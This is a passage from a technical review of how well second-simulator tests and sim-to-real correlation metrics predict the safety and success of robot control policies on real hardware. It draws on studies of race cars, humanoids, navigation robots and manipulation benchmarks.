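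Lowering λ until the cost is close to the budget also deliberately uses up the safety margin. With so few trials, a policy whose true cost is slightly over the budget can easily have a measured cost slightly under it, and the procedure would then accept that policy. An engineer who copies the procedure should run the chosen policy in new trials before relying on its score.

Plain domain randomization has no λ to adjust, so the main comparison is somewhat uneven. As and colleagues addressed this on the physical race car by giving domain randomization a comparable control, a stricter budget during training, which they set to 7.5 and then to 0. These budgets lowered the cost on the car, but not enough to meet the real limit.

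A stricter budget is less targeted than SPiDR's penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, lowering the budget by 10 has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the cost of every step, whatever the car is doing. SPiDR concentrates the extra cost on actions whose results are uncertain, so a policy can avoid most of it by driving more predictably. The experiment doesn't isolate this advantage, because with a budget of 0 the training method failed to find a policy that met the constraint, a known difficulty with such budgets. The stricter budget might have worked with a better training method.

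### Do the simulated and physical results agree?

Only the race car was tested both in a mismatched simulator and on hardware. The Go1's simulated scores come from training, so they can't show whether a second simulator would have predicted its failures.

| System | Mismatched simulator | Methods tested there | Methods tested on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 and four RWRL tasks | Held-out parameters | Nominal training, domain randomization, RAMU, SPiDR | None |
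| Race car | Tyre forces and motor dynamics | Nominal training, domain randomization, RAMU, SPiDR | Domain randomization, with and without a stricter budget; SPiDR |
| Unitree Go1 | None | None | Domain randomization, RAMU, SPiDR |

For the race car, the simulated test correctly predicted the hardware results for both methods tested on the real car. Domain randomization exceeded the budget in the second simulator and on the car, while SPiDR met it in both. This is encouraging because the second simulator includes the tyre forces that an engineer would expect to matter on a real car.

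The simulator tests matched the car results for both methods, but two matches are weak evidence. Domain randomization failed every mismatched test in the study, so predicting its failure on the car didn't require a good model of that car. SPiDR succeeded on the car after As and colleagues had adjusted λ there, so its success doesn't confirm a prediction about a policy fixed in advance. A stricter test would be to freeze a set of policies with different values of λ, run each in the second simulator and on the car, and see whether the same ones exceed the budget. If they did, an engineer could choose λ in the second simulator and avoid the riskier trials on the car.

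RAMU's results suggest that the kind of mismatch matters more than the number of tasks. Four tests with held-out parameters found little difference between RAMU and SPiDR. The test with different equations found a larger difference, and so did the trials on the Go1. The RWRL results alone gave no reason to expect that a real robot would fall in 88 per cent of its trials with one of the two methods.

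The evidence is too limited to conclude that tests with different equations predict hardware results better. RAMU never ran on the physical car, and the Go1 had no mismatched simulator, so RAMU's two poor results come from different machines. The failures also differed, since RAMU exceeded a cost budget in the simulated car but couldn't do the task on the Go1. A second simulator for the Go1, with delayed motors or different contact physics, could have shown whether RAMU's falls were predictable.

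Most of the costs that As and colleagues measured appear only in plots, as means with standard errors over five seeds. They give no figures in the text for how far domain randomization exceeded the budget on either machine, or for the cost of each seed's policy. The plots show that the cost rose on the hardware, but readers can only estimate from them whether the second simulator predicted the size of the rise for the race car.

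All the hardware results also come from the team that developed SPiDR. Tangri and Calliess later compared SPiDR with their own method entirely in simulation, where SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward.

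## What does a check in a second physics engine catch before a robot runs?

Teams that build legged and humanoid robots often run a simpler test than the ones in the SPiDR study. They train a policy in a fast simulator on a graphics card, then run it in a different physics engine before they switch on the robot. The second engine can reveal that the policy relies on the first engine's physics. It can also reveal software mistakes, such as sending the left knee's command to the right hip, before they make a 100-kilogram machine fall over.

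### The routine

*Humanoid-Gym* (Gu, Wang and Chen, 2024) provides free software for this routine and tests it on two humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall. The policy trains in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator, on 8,192 copies of the robot in parallel. It then runs in MuJoCo, on flat ground like that in training and on much more difficult uneven ground. Gu and colleagues report that their policies crossed both kinds of ground in MuJoCo and that both real robots then walked without further training.

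Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, add a third engine. Their procedure for a humanoid called the Booster T1 is:

1. Measure the torque and speed limits of the real motors and enter them in the simulated robot.
2. Train the policy in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, with 4,096 copies of the robot.
3. Export the policy to a form that the robot's software can load, and run it in MuJoCo.
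4. Run it in another simulator, Webots, using the robot model and software interface intended for deployment.
5. Run it on the robot.

If the policy fails in MuJoCo, Webots or on the robot, the team can change the example motions, randomization ranges or simulator settings and retrain it.

*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) splits the software checks into smaller steps. A script checks item by item that the exported policy receives the same observations and produces the same actions as in training. The policy then runs in ordinary MuJoCo. Finally, the controller and a simulated robot run as separate programs and exchange messages through the real robot's communication software, so the controller acts on slightly old sensor readings, as it will on the real robot.

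A policy from this system performed a 43-second dance on a real AgiBot X2 Ultra humanoid. The policy had trained in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics cards, so the checks in ordinary MuJoCo did not use an independent physics engine and mainly tested the software. As a safeguard, the controller on the robot damps all motion if the sensor data are stale, a joint passes its limit or the pelvis tilts more than about 60 degrees.

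### Software errors and physics errors

The faults that a second engine can expose fall into two groups, although wrong gains and delays can belong to either.

| Fault | What happens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint order | The command for one joint goes to another, because the two programs number the joints differently | Software |
| Scaling or units | The program reads degrees as radians, or omits a factor that training applied | Software |
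| Gains | The joints pull towards their target angles more weakly or strongly than in training | Software if someone entered the wrong number, physics if the motors can't deliver the torque |
| Delay | The policy acts on old joint angles | Software if a program is slow, physics if the lag comes from the sensors or motors |
| Reliance on one contact model | The gait needs grip or bounce that only the training engine supplies | Physics |

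Small software mistakes can have large effects. On the Booster T1, the target angle of each joint is its standing angle plus 0.25 times the policy's output. An output of 1 moves the target by 0.25 radians, or 14 degrees. If the deployment program leaves out the 0.25 multiplier, the same output moves the target by 57 degrees and the leg kicks.

Gains set how strongly a joint responds. The lower-level controller usually computes the torque as

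τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d·q̇,

where q* is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed. With K_p = 35, a stationary joint 0.2 radians from its target receives 7 newton-metres. With K_p = 20, it receives only 4, and a leg that should hold the robot up may sag.

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has to remove many such mismatches to connect several simulators to one training program. It converts angles to radians, rescales the policy's outputs for each engine, and clips them to the limits of the motors and controllers. It also aligns friction, gravity, time steps and gains as far as each engine allows.

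Software and physics errors need different fixes. An engineer can correct a joint list in minutes and keep the policy, but a policy that relies on unrealistic contact needs retraining. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the engineer can run the exported policy in the training engine again, this time through the deployment software. If it fails, the software is at fault, because the physics hasn't changed. If it works in the training engine and fails only in the second engine, the cause is more likely the physics or the second engine's model of the robot.

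The check covers only the code it runs. A short MuJoCo script with its own joint list can pass even if the list in the robot's program is wrong. The Webots stage in Booster Lab and the separate programs in LocoMuJoCo reduce this risk because they use the robot's own interface.

A robust policy can also pass the check despite a mistake. Gu and colleagues vary motor strength by about 5 per cent and add delays of up to 10 milliseconds during training. Their policy would probably tolerate slightly wrong gains, so a pass in MuJoCo wouldn't show that the gains are right.

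The papers on Humanoid-Gym, Booster Lab and LocoMuJoCo don't report how many faults the checks caught or how many policies they rejected, so the table lists only what the checks can expose.

### How well do policies survive a change of engine?

In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested policies in both directions between two engines: MuJoCoUni, which runs many copies of MuJoCo at once, and MotrixSim, a separate engine made by Motphys, a company that took part in the study. For each of four tasks on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, they ran one policy trained in each engine for 100 episodes in both engines. An episode counted as a success if it did not end early. In the three tasks with a reference motion to copy, they also measured the average distance between the robot's joints and that motion.

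| Task | Trained in | Success, same engine | Success, other engine | Joint error, same engine | Joint error, other engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| | MuJoCoUni | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 21.7 mm | 21.9 mm |
| | MuJoCoUni | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19.7 mm | 20.4 mm |
| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 0.92 | 51.5 mm | 56.8 mm |
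| | MuJoCoUni | 0.97 | 0.91 | 51.9 mm | 53.2 mm |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 44.7 mm | 59.6 mm |
| | MuJoCoUni | 1.00 | 1.00 | 43.1 mm | 62.0 mm |

Only the shuttle run produced extra failures. If the two engines were equally hard for the policy, a gap as large as 1.00 to 0.92 would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A gap as large as 0.97 to 0.91 would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time, so that drop is less certain.

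In the wall flip, every episode succeeded even though the joint error rose by 33 per cent for one policy and 44 per cent for the other, so the success rate missed the change. A safety cost that counts joints near their limits, like the one for the Go1, could also rise sharply while success stays at 1.00, but Jia and colleagues did not measure such a cost.

Near-perfect agreement between engines is evidence that the policy doesn't depend on the details in which the two differ, at least for that task and those conditions. But 100 successes in 100 episodes still allow a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, and each policy comes from a single training run. Both engines run behind the same UniLab interface, so the test doesn't cover the robot's own software. It also can't reveal errors that the engines share.

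Agreement between the engines means more when we know that a policy can fail the test. Walking on flat ground may be so easy that almost any reasonable policy passes in both engines. The shuttle run is better evidence because it shows that the engines differ enough to cause failures.

Lei and colleagues found far less agreement on the same robot. They trained policies to copy 14 motions in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim or Genesis, then ran the policies in all three simulators and in MuJoCo. A run failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a metre.

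| Trained in | Success in Isaac Gym | Success in Isaac Sim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

The result can depend on which second engine is used. An engineer who trained policies in Isaac Sim would see them succeed 60 per cent of the time in Genesis and 4 per cent in MuJoCo.

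Several differences between the studies could explain why UniLab's policies transferred so much better. Lei and colleagues did not randomize physical parameters in this comparison, while UniLab can randomize foot friction and other quantities in its G1 tasks. The studies also used different motions and rules for failure. The choice of physics engine probably explains only part of the gap, since policies from Isaac Gym succeeded in only a third of their runs in Isaac Sim, even though both simulators use NVIDIA's PhysX engine. Settings, robot models and interfaces may matter as much as how an engine computes motion.

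### Training in several engines at once

PolySim tries to prevent these failures by training a single policy on the combined experience of simulated robots running simultaneously in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis. This extends domain randomization from the parameters of one engine to the engines themselves, so training can include some structural mismatches.

The policies were tested in MuJoCo, which supplied no training data. Those trained in all three training engines succeeded in about 56 per cent of runs, compared with 3.6 per cent for those trained in Isaac Sim alone, the weakest single engine. The abstract gives this difference as an improvement of 52.8 per cent, but the figure is in percentage points. The gain over training in Isaac Gym alone, the strongest single engine, was only 6.4 points.

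That smaller gain could easily be chance. Lei and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but the published success rates are consistent with ten runs of each motion, or 140 in total. If so, the gain was from 70 successes to 79. Adding an engine to training didn't always help. Policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeded in 10 per cent of MuJoCo runs, slightly below the 12 per cent for policies trained in Genesis alone.

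In a separate comparison on one motion, policies trained in a single engine with randomized parameters succeeded in 10 per cent of MuJoCo runs, as did a policy trained in two engines. The policy trained in all three succeeded every time. Policies trained in the engines one after another did worse than those trained in them together, and on average they succeeded less often in MuJoCo than policies trained in a single engine. One likely reason is that the policy forgets what it learned in the earlier engines.

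Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. The proof assumes that some mixture has a smaller worst-case error than the best engine, which is most of what it sets out to show. This can be true, but only under a condition that the paper doesn't discuss. If the real robot's next state is one definite point, the Wasserstein distance between that point and a mixture of predictions is just a weighted average:

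D_mixture = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_nD_n,

where D_i is the distance for engine i and w_i is its share of the mixture. An average can't be smaller than its smallest term. For any one state and action, then, the mixture is never closer to the robot than the best engine is.

Mixing helps only if the engines have their largest errors in different situations. Suppose one engine is off by 0.01 radians when a foot is on the ground and 0.05 when it lands, and another is off by 0.05 on the ground and 0.01 at landing. Each has a worst error of 0.05, but an equal mixture has an error of 0.03 in both situations. If both engines are off by 0.05 at landing, every mixture is too. An engineer can't tell which case applies without data from the robot.

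Lei and colleagues report that all the policies they deployed on a real G1 worked without further training. These policies had been trained in several engines and with randomized parameters. The paper doesn't report the number of trials or any result for a single-engine policy on the robot, so it doesn't show whether the extra engines helped there.

An engine used in training is no longer an independent test. The policies trained in all three engines scored 100 per cent in Isaac Sim, but Isaac Sim was one of those engines, so only the MuJoCo result tests them under physics they weren't trained on. Booster Lab's tests in MuJoCo and Webots can gradually lose their independence too, if the team adjusts the training after each failure. A team with three engines could avoid this by leaving one unused until it has chosen the final policy.

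### Is MuJoCo closer to reality than Isaac Gym?

Many teams treat MuJoCo as the more realistic engine. If they are right, passing a test in MuJoCo is evidence that a policy will work on the real robot as well as in another simulator. Gu and colleagues make this claim directly, based on two sets of plots, and suggest that researchers without a robot can validate their policies in MuJoCo.

In one comparison, a leg swings back and forth so that its joints follow a sine wave, and the curves from MuJoCo and the real robot nearly coincide. Isaac Gym wasn't included, so the comparison can't show which engine is closer to the real robot. It may not be an independent check of MuJoCo either, because the team had already calibrated MuJoCo to the robot and doesn't say whether it used the same leg swings to do so.

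The other set plots the motion of the left knee and left ankle for all three over five seconds of walking at a commanded speed of 0.5, presumably in metres per second. The MuJoCo curves look closer to the robot's than the Isaac Gym curves do. Gu and colleagues don't give a numerical error or the number of runs, and they don't say which of their two humanoids produced the data. The motion of two joints on one leg is also little evidence about slipping, contact forces or falls.

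The larger problem is that the paper describes calibrating MuJoCo but not Isaac Gym. The plots may therefore show only that a calibrated simulator matches a robot better than an uncalibrated one. A fair comparison would calibrate both engines with the same robot data and then measure how well each predicts new motions.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, give a practical reason to suspect that calibration matters more than the choice of engine. They chose MuJoCo as the trusted simulator for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, because it is easy to use, runs on many kinds of computer and fits their existing tools. Extensive measurement of the robot then made the simulator reliable enough for policies to transfer. They warn that parameters measured for one simulator may not carry over exactly to another, so an engineer can't copy the calibrated values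 into Isaac Gym and expect the same motion.

Training for the Apollo robot uses MuJoCo as well as Isaac Lab, so a good score in MuJoCo is not an independent test result. A policy first learns to walk in Isaac Lab with a simplified robot that has no joint friction, delay or torque limits. A new policy then trains in MuJoCo to imitate the first policy's movements, and this new policy runs on the real robot.

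The data from Booster Lab can't be used to answer the question either. Chen and colleagues compare hip and knee motion in MuJoCo and on the real T1, at 0.6 and 2.0 metres per second, and find cycles of similar shape. But they had already entered the measured motor limits in the simulated robot, and they show no corresponding curves from Isaac Lab.

### When the engines agree and the robot fails

Singh, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback*, trained policies in MuJoCo and checked them in another simulator, Choreonoid, for HRP-5P, a robot 182 centimetres tall that weighs 105 kilograms. The same controller code ran in both simulators and on the robot, which reduced the chance of a software mismatch. They saw only small differences between the policies' behaviour in the two engines. They give no success rates or joint errors, so we can't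 tell whether the agreement was as close as UniLab's.

They used Choreonoid for tests on uneven ground because they found its contact simulation more stable there than MuJoCo's. This is another reason not to assume MuJoCo is the more realistic engine for every purpose.

On the real robot, some policies swung the legs badly enough for the feet to hit each other, which had not happened in simulation. Singh and colleagues traced the problem to the motors, which did not deliver the torque that the policy commanded. They suspect the main cause was the voltage that a spinning motor generates, which opposes the voltage driving it. An ordinary simulator applies the commanded torque exactly, so changing the physics engine doesn't expose the problem.

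They imitated the effect in training by reducing the torque in proportion to the joint's speed:

τ_applied = τ_requested − k·q̇,

with k drawn at random between 5 and 40 every tenth of a second. At a joint speed of 2 radians per second, the motor loses between 10 and 80 newton-metres. They then compared three policies on the robot:

| Weak torque simulated in training | Policy receives the measured torque | Result on the robot |
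|---|---|---|
| No | No | Feet collided |
| Yes | No | Feet collided, with a faster leg swing |
| Yes | Yes | Stable walking, with no collisions |

The policy that trained with weak torque but received no measurement of it had appeared robust in simulation. Another policy trained without weak torque, but its training episodes ended whenever the feet came within 20 centimetres of each other. This prevented the collisions on the robot, but the torque became unstable and the joints made a noise.

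Singh and colleagues concluded that a simulated test environment was "not a credible alternative" to testing on the robot. Their remedy also required a real robot, because they set the range of k by comparing the simulation with logs from one of its runs.

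## How well do simulated scores predict scores on real robots?

Two simulators agreed with each other about the HRP-5P humanoid, but the real robot behaved differently. One robot isn't enough to establish how often this happens, so researchers run a set of policies both in simulation and on hardware, then measure how closely the two sets of scores agree.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, or SRCC, which Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. It is Pearson's r, calculated with one point per policy. If sᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, hᵢ is its score on hardware, and s̄ and h̄ are the averages, then

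r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² ).

An r of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and an r near 0 means the simulated scores are almost no help in predicting the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a low r is a problem even if the policies do well on the robot, because an engineer can't tell whether a change that raises the simulated score will help or hurt in reality.

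Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores. With n policies and no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of policy i.

A rank correlation penalises every swap of neighbours equally, whether the two policies' real scores are close or far apart. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) accounts for the size of the mistake. *SimFoundry* (2026), a paper on generating simulated scenes, describes the calculation. Each policy is given the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies. An MMRV of 0 means that the simulator ranked every pair correctly.

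Suppose an engineer measures how often four policies break a joint limit:

| Policy | Episodes with a violation, simulation | Episodes with a violation, robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 22% |
| C | 3% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 40% |

Here r is 0.95. The simulator's only ranking mistake is swapping B and C, which lowers ρ to 0.80. MMRV is only 0.01 because those two policies differ by just 2 percentage points on the robot. The simulator scores well on all three measures even though every policy breaks the limit at least six times as often on the robot as in simulation. If the engineer allows violations in 5 per cent of episodes, all four policies pass in simulation but fail on the robot.

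The measures don't detect this because they don't depend on the level of the simulated scores. Dividing every simulated violation rate by ten would leave r unchanged, and ρ and MMRV use the simulated scores only to rank the policies. The average absolute error does depend on the level, and in this example it is 20 percentage points. For a safety limit, the number of policies that pass in simulation but fail on the robot is also useful.

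### Sliding along walls

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether the winner of a simulated navigation contest would also win on a real robot. In the contest, the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a policy receives camera images and has to navigate to a goal at given coordinates. They trained nine policies by reinforcement learning in Habitat, the contest's simulator. They then ran each policy 45 times in simulation and 45 times on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room with cardboard obstacles. The simulated runs used a 3D scan of the room, so they had the same walls, obstacles, starting points and goals. The robot's runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

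With the contest's settings, the correlation (r) between success rates in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. For SPL, a score that also rewards short paths, r was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas the real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line passed through the wall, so a policy could earn a better score by cutting across corners.

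They then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest r, trying sliding on and off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The policies and their robot scores stayed the same. The best setting had no sliding and no movement error:

| | Contest settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| r for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| r for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
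| Average SPL in simulation (0.57 on the robot) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The tuned figures are probably somewhat too high for new policies, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same robot scores that they then used to calculate r. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only nine policies. For an r of 0.844, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.41 to 0.97. Still, sliding is a real error in the simulator's physics and has an obvious effect on the scores, so luck in choosing the settings is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

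The setting with the highest r had no movement error, which is unrealistic because real robots don't move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error didn't match the conditions in the room.

Only three of the nine policies had trained with sliding. Their SPL fell about twice as much as that of the other six between the contest simulator and the robot (0.16 compared with 0.08), as one would expect if they had learned to exploit sliding. On the robot, however, they scored slightly higher on average (0.61 compared with 0.55). This flaw in the simulator also helped policies trained without it, since any policy that bumped into a wall could slide past instead of getting stuck. A test simulator that understates the effects of collisions can therefore hide clumsy driving even in policies trained without this flaw.

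### Results from 2026

Four studies from 2026 compared simulated and real scores for manipulation, in which a robot picks up, moves or assembles objects. The studies mostly tested policies trained on demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in thousands of simulated indoor scenes and took the real-robot scores from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced programme of robot tests. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The team trained a version for each task on data from the real robot, then ran each version on that robot and in simulation. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods that supplement robot demonstrations with videos of people doing the task. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*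 (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which describes version 1.5 of the PRM-as-a-Judge toolkit, compared how nine models ranked on the simulated and real halves of the RoboDojo benchmark.

| Study | What each point represents | How the simulated and real tests correspond | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One policy, picking up objects | Different scenes; 752 real picking tasks | r = 0.96, ρ = 0.98 |
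| Yang and colleagues | One robot on one task, 22 pairs in all | Same policy, with object layouts matched one by one | r = 0.97, average error 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Xiao and colleagues, robot demonstrations only | One method on one task, 16 pairs in all | Reconstructed scenes; separate policies for simulation and robot | r = 0.97, ρ = 0.94, MMRV = 0.014 |
| Xiao and colleagues, with human videos | As above | As above | r = 0.89, ρ = 0.85, MMRV = 0.06 |
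| Liu and colleagues | One model, nine in all | Two leaderboards with six tasks in common | ρ = 0.58 for success, 0.22 for near-success, 0.18 for furthest progress |

In the table, agreement between simulated and real scores ranges from almost perfect to almost none, but the studies differ too much in design to rank the simulators by these numbers.

### Why the correlations differ

Part of the spread comes from what the points represent. An engineer usually wants to know which of several policies is best at one task. Yang and colleagues' r doesn't measure this, because each of their 22 points pairs a robot with a task, always using a version of the same model. A high r shows that tasks that are hard for the real robot are also hard in simulation. That is useful, but the wrong policy for a task might still score highest in simulation. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated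 Objects* (2026) moves even further from comparing policies by calculating SRCC over simulated objects, with one point per object.

Mixing tasks can produce a high r even if the simulator always picks the wrong winner. Suppose two policies attempt an easy task and a hard one:

| Task | Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 80% | 84% |
| Easy | B | 84% | 80% |
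| Hard | A | 10% | 14% |
| Hard | B | 14% | 10% |

Over the four points, r is 0.99, because the difference between the tasks is much larger than the difference between the policies. But B scores higher than A on both tasks in simulation and lower on both on the robot. Xiao and colleagues' r also mixes tasks of very different difficulty. With human videos, the simulated success rates were 57 to 82 per cent for putting a mug on a plate and 2 to 35 per cent for fitting a ring onto a peg. They calculate MMRV separately for each task, so it is better evidence than r that their simulator ranks methods correctly. Its value of 0.06 means that each method's worst ranking mistake was, on average, with a method whose success rate on the robot differed from its own by 6 percentage points.

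Even within a single task, r depends heavily on how much the policies differ, because a set that includes both very good and very poor policies is easy to rank. Calculated from the success rates on the two RoboDojo leaderboards, r is 0.71 across the nine models. It drops to 0.19 without π0.5, the best model on both, so nearly all the linear agreement comes from one model that is clearly ahead of the rest. The experimenter's choices can also widen or narrow the differences. Kim and colleagues found that an older model, π0, was 14 per cent behind π0.5 with some wordings of the instruction, but within 1 per cent of it with wordings common in their training data.

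Chance probably lowered the RoboDojo correlations as well. On the real robots, π0.5 succeeded in 17 per cent of trials and none of the other models reached 5 per cent. The published percentages are consistent with 170 trials for most models, which would mean eight successes for the model in second place and three for each of the two tied for sixth. A few lucky or unlucky trials could reorder most of the ranking. The near-success and progress scores come from a learned model that estimates from video how much of the task is complete. If it scores simulated and real videos differently, the rankings will differ too. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated performance can't replace real performance. That is reasonable advice for leaderboard users, but the data don't show how much of the mismatch comes from errors in the physics and how much from noise in the scores.

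Simulated scores can predict real ones much better when the simulated scene matches the real one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares robot results with results from two sets of simulated tasks. For a general-purpose benchmark, r was −0.475, so models that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. For simulations built to mirror the real experiments, r was 0.895. Kadian and colleagues found that removing 5 per cent of the triangles in the scan used for a simulated room lowered r by 23 per cent. But MolmoSpaces reached 0.96 without matching individual scenes. Averaging over many scenes can apparently also make simulated scores predictive, at least for a task as simple as picking up an object. In MolmoSpaces, this task counts as a success once the object rises by a centimetre.

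Tuning the physics helped less in 2026 than it had for LoCoBot. For 14 of their 22 pairs, Yang and colleagues compared simulated scores before and after fitting the simulator to measurements of the robots. Fitting raised r only from 0.952 to 0.967, although it reduced the average error by a fifth. Their simulator already predicted well which tasks would be hard. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the friction of some objects and of the gripper's fingertips, mostly for stacking and insertion, but don't report r without the adjustment. Tuning probably matters most when the simulator has a large error that directly affects the score, as sliding did in Habitat.

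The gap between simulated and real scores also depends on the task. On the six tasks that RoboDojo includes both in simulation and on real robots, the models made less progress on the real robots overall. The drop was largest for sorting objects, hanging mugs and inserting tubes, while filling a pen holder went slightly better on the real robots. Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to precise alignment and complicated contact, which simulators approximate most heavily. In RoboDojo's full set of simulated tasks, the models did best in the category that tests precision. That suggests the simulator makes precise work too easy, though the category may not include the same kinds of movement.

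### What the correlations leave open about safety

None of these correlations compares a simulated safety cost with a real one. The scores measure whether the robot completes its task, or how far it gets. A robot that knocks over a glass while putting a mug on a plate could still get a full score. Kadian and colleagues ended any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot, but they give correlations only for success and SPL. As and colleagues did measure the same safety cost for their race car in a second simulator and on hardware. But only two methods went through both tests, which is too few for a meaningful correlation, because any two points with different scores give an r of exactly 1 or −1.

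The policies' training also limits what the manipulation results imply. The models in MolmoSpaces and Genie Sim learned from real data, so training never rewarded them for exploiting errors in the simulator that later tested them. Policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation may exploit errors that the test simulator shares. For these policies, the r of 0.18 from the untuned Habitat simulator is probably more relevant than the 0.97 from Genie Sim. The Habitat result is an imperfect precedent for continuous control, however, because the LoCoBot policies chose from four fixed commands: turn left, turn right, move forward and stop.

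Xiao and colleagues' results don't help screen an individual policy either, because the team trained one policy on simulated demonstrations to run in the simulator and another on real demonstrations to run on the robot. Their correlations show whether a training method that does well in simulation also does well in reality.

Checking a policy against a safety limit also requires more accuracy than ranking policies does. Yang and colleagues' average error of 0.04 is small for task scores that can range from 0 to 1. But if a simulator's violation rates were off by 4 percentage points, a policy with a simulated rate of 2 per cent could have a rate of 6 per cent on the robot, which would break a limit of 5 per cent.

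Correlation is harder to measure for safety than for task success. Constrained training pushes policies towards similar safety costs, often close to the budget, and if no policy has any violations in simulation, r can't be calculated because the formula divides by zero. When violations are rare, random variation in the robot trials hides the correlation. Suppose a simulator predicted every policy's true violation rate perfectly, and the rates were spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent. With ten robot trials per policy, r would average only about 0.39. With a hundred, it would average about 0.80. For task success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, ten trials per policy would give an r of about 0.91.

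Researchers could get a clearer correlation by including policies with high violation rates, but they would then have to run the robot with policies they expect to be unsafe.

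## What can a sim-to-sim result prove, and what does it leave unknown?

An engineer without robot trials has only two measured costs to reason from, one in the training simulator A and one in the test simulator B. The cost on the robot also depends on how B differs from reality:

C_real(π) = C_A(π) + [C_B(π) − C_A(π)] + [C_real(π) − C_B(π)].

The test measures every term on the right except the last bracket. Suppose a policy has a cost of 18 in A and 22 in B, and the limit is 25. The policy is safe on the robot only if its cost there is at most 3 higher than in B. The engineer still has to judge whether B could underestimate the cost by more than that.

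The same reasoning applies to the physics. Any true distance D between sets of dynamics, such as the total variation or Wasserstein distance, satisfies the triangle inequality:

D(A, real) ≤ D(A, B) + D(B, real).

Suppose that after the same action, simulator A puts a joint at 0.50 radians and simulator B puts it at 0.52. If the real joint ends up at 0.51, A is off by 0.01, and if it ends up at 0.60, A is off by 0.10. The gap between the simulators is 0.02 in both cases, so the test gives the same result. Even perfect agreement between the simulators would show only that they are equally far from reality.

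That remaining gap can be large, and it varies between engines. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a manipulation study in which the pose error was 45 with one contact engine and 134 with another on the same simulation platform.

### What the test can establish

If a policy stays within its safety budget in simulator A but clearly exceeds it in simulator B, its safety depends on something that differs between the two. One such failure refutes the claim that the policy is safe under any reasonable physics. The engineer can then look for the cause by removing the differences one at a time. A pass is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the policy's safety doesn't depend on these particular differences under the conditions tested.

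The test can also show that one training method is safer than another under a specified mismatch. SPiDR's advantage over plain domain randomization on PointGoal2, for example, holds for the changes in damping and mass that As and colleagues tested. Wong and colleagues warn that two methods can look equally good in simulation and still transfer differently. This happened with SPiDR and RAMU, which performed alike on the RWRL tasks but not on the Go1.

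Because B's dynamics are known exactly, researchers can also find out which part of a method matters. For SPiDR, that part was the penalty, which As and colleagues could compare with the true rise in cost. On a robot, estimating that rise would have taken many trials.

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), a blog post by Nan Jiang, distinguishes two kinds of simulator. A "digital twin" closely replicates the real system, and researchers deploy the policy trained in it. A "vibe simulator" captures only the essential dynamics. Researchers use it to test the algorithm and everything around it, from data collection to evaluation, and then discard the trained policy. According to Jiang, success in a vibe simulator guarantees nothing about the real system, but failure there can rule out approaches that had no chance of working.

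Jiang classifies sim-to-real robotics under digital twins. In a sim-to-sim test, a vibe simulator is enough for comparing training methods, but screening a policy for a particular robot requires something close to a digital twin.

### When the second simulator is at fault

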